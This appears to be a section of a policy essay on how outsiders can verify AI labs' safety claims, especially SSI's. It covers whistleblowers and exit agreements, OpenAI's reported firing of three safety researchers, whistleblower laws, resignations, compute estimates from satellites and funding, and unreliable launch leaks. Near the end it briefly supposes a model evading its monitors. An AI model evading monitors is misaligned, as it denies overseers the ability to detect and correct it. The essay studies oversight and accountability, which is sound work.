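An employee may know things that an auditor would miss. She can tell whether the lab left a model off the list it gave the auditor, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and what managers do when a safety test could make them miss a deadline. She also sees how the lab operates when it isn't preparing for an audit.

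*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already asked OpenAI about the break-in, but its answer of 31 August didn't mention the warnings. The lawmakers learned of them through the newspaper's sources.

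An employee can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and she may know little about other teams' work. Documents make her account much more credible. If the lab has published a hash of a test report, anyone can confirm that a leaked copy is genuine, as long as she also leaks the random number the lab added before hashing.

### What keeps employees quiet

AI labs normally make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but shares can keep people quiet without any contract. An SSI employee with 0.1% of the company would have held shares worth $32 million on paper at its April 2025 valuation. She probably couldn't sell them freely, and a public warning might destroy much of their value.

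Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported the terms. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

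Nobody knows how many people the exit agreements silenced. According to Vox, the agreements barred people from acknowledging that such agreements existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a quiet former employee was content or had signed one. Outsiders have the same difficulty with SSI, which hasn't published the terms it offers people who leave.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

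OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

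Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use it for recruiting, and IT failed to remove her access when she asked.

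The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing secrets, while the three know only what OpenAI told them. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while talking to an auditor. But OpenAI's remaining staff can tell little from the company's statement about which conversations could get them fired.

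The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. It didn't, and METR was among the assessors it let in that November. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether employees now tell those assessors less.

A leaker at SSI would be easier to identify than one at a large company. If she revealed two unrelated facts, each known to a fifth of the staff, about three people at a lab of 50 would have known both, including her. At a company of 5,000, about 200 would have. Large numbers also protect people who speak openly. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition on pacing AI development, nearly eight times SSI's workforce.

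### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These reports are protected even if no law was broken, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, for which the act sets a high threshold.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that this protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on capabilities and happens to see a failed safety test might not qualify. SSI says it works on safety and capabilities together, so its engineers could argue that they all qualify.

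Whether SB 53 protects employees also depends on whom they tell. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as the people an employee can tell. An employee who went to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR couldn't rely on the law. Large developers must offer staff an anonymous internal channel, according to CalMatters, but a lab without revenue doesn't have to.

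The public may learn very little from an employee's protected report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers at companies of any size, and sometimes lets them go to the press, for example if the public faces imminent danger. It wouldn't protect someone who reported a danger that involved no breach of EU law.

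No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn about safety. Sayidali and colleagues favour Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, which would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues note that an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government might have had no protection under current law.

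| Law | Covers a small lab? | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, once it starts a training run above 10^26 operations | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Only some employees, and only reports to certain people |
| New York's general labour law | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only covers work in New York, where SSI has no known office |
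| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | No | May not help if the lab only uses its model in-house |
| US securities law | Yes | No | Only covers reports of possible violations, such as lying to investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, as introduced | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Still a proposal |

### Resignations and sworn testimony

Employees who can't reveal what they saw can still resign in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes his warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control.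 His warning is good evidence of what a well-placed researcher believes, but such a general warning gives outsiders nothing they can check about a particular model.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 was more informative. He had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that he criticised the company for underinvesting in the team's work. He also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders could compare this with OpenAI's earlier promise to give the team computing power, a promise that Fortune reported the company never kept.

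Departures are harder to interpret when people don't explain why they left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI within a short time, including its head of safety systems. A cluster like this is more worrying than one departure, but the alignment teams were also going through a messy reorganisation. A lab with 50 staff and 15% annual turnover would lose seven or eight people a year even if nothing was wrong. When Daniel Gross left SSI for Meta, outsiders learned nothing about SSI's safety work.

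Courts can make people answer questions they would otherwise avoid, and lying under oath is a crime. Sutskever gave sworn testimony in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that before OpenAI's independent directors removed Altman, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of the screenshots in it came from another executive, Mira Murati. This helped outsiders judge how much of the memo rested on his own observations, but the testimony came almost two years after Altman's removal, and only because Musk sued.

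### What chips and electricity reveal

Training a large model leaves physical traces even if nobody outside the lab uses the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits, partly by looking at their cooling equipment.

Suppose such evidence shows that a lab's site can draw 250 megawatts, FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's computing in 2028. If each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run 100,000 chips. At 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second each, the chips would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about six days. A regulator could then ask the lab whether it had passed the threshold, instead of waiting for the lab to report it.

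Satellite images are less useful for checking on a lab that rents its computers. The Decoder notes that SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before it turned to Nvidia. Google's data centres serve many customers, and a satellite image can't show which customer is using a particular chip. Most of what outsiders know about SSI's hardware comes from the companies' announcements and press reports.

SSI's funding puts a rough ceiling on its past computing power. It had raised about $3 billion before the Nvidia deal. If it had spent all the money renting chips at $2 an hour, it could have run about 86,000 of them continuously for two years. The real number was probably much lower because SSI also has to pay its staff, although Google's parent company is an investor and may have offered a discount. At $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations on the older chips in the earlier example would cost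 about $140 million. SSI could therefore have afforded to become a frontier developer under California law, but outsiders don't know whether it did. They also can't work out its new capacity from the tenfold increase, because they don't know the starting figure.

Job adverts and patents can hint at what a lab is working on. Sutskever has said that SSI's research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", so adverts for neuroscientists would be consistent with that. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, but a lab that prefers secrecy can choose not to file any. A patent on a new way to monitor AI models would show that the lab had invented the method, but not that it used it.

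None of these traces shows whether a model is aligned. A lab could use 100,000 chips for a month to search a model for signs of deception or to make it more capable, and the electricity bill would look much the same. SSI's move to Nvidia suggests that it plans much larger experiments, but any lab with promising results would want those, whether it was careful or careless.

### The model that was due in August

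Leaks and rumours can tell outsiders about a lab's plans, but their sources may have a financial interest in the lab. In July 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI would launch a model in August, according to FutureSearch. Baker founded Atreides, one of SSI's investors, so he was in a good position to know SSI's plans, but he also stood to gain if people thought the company was close to a product.

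On 26 August, Globes reported that the launch was due by early the following week. It added that some experts believed SSI had already launched the model secretly and that people close to Sutskever were testing it. It also quoted an X post by a University of Toronto researcher praising a model from an anonymous company. But Globes didn't name the experts, and the post as quoted didn't mention SSI. Baker was the only named source for the launch.

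SSI launched nothing in August. FutureSearch reported that no model had appeared by 25 November, and none had appeared by 5 December either. In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something in 2026. It has since cut that estimate to 3%.

Baker may still have reported a real plan that SSI later postponed, and the missed date doesn't show that SSI has no model. But a launch date is one of the easier things to leak accurately, because many people at a company know it. Globes also reported experts' guesses that SSI's model could keep learning as it read, and that this should make it safer. These guesses deserve less trust than the date did, because outsiders can't test them by waiting. If SSI's model does change its own weights as it reads, it would be harder to audit, because the version auditors tested would soon be out of date.

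### Which claims this evidence can refute or support

Leaks can refute a claim about a model's behaviour more easily than they can support one. If SSI said that its models had never evaded their monitors, one genuine log of an evasion would prove it wrong. Statements from ten employees that they had never seen an evasion would be only weak support, because all ten might be relying on the same faulty monitor.

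Employees are most useful for checking precautions. They know whether the monitors were running and whether an experiment went ahead after a safety reviewer objected. If several former employees with no shares in the lab separately described the same review process, outsiders would have good reason to believe that it existed, though not that it was sufficient. Physical traces can occasionally refute a claim about precautions too. If a lab said it had shut down a data centre during a pause, records of the site's electricity use could show that it was still running.

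A promise about the future is the hardest claim to support. An employee could show that SSI had already broken its promise to keep safety ahead, perhaps by sharing a plan to start a training run before the safety tests on the last model had finished. She could also describe a time when SSI delayed its research to keep the promise, which would be some evidence of good faith. But she couldn't know what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.
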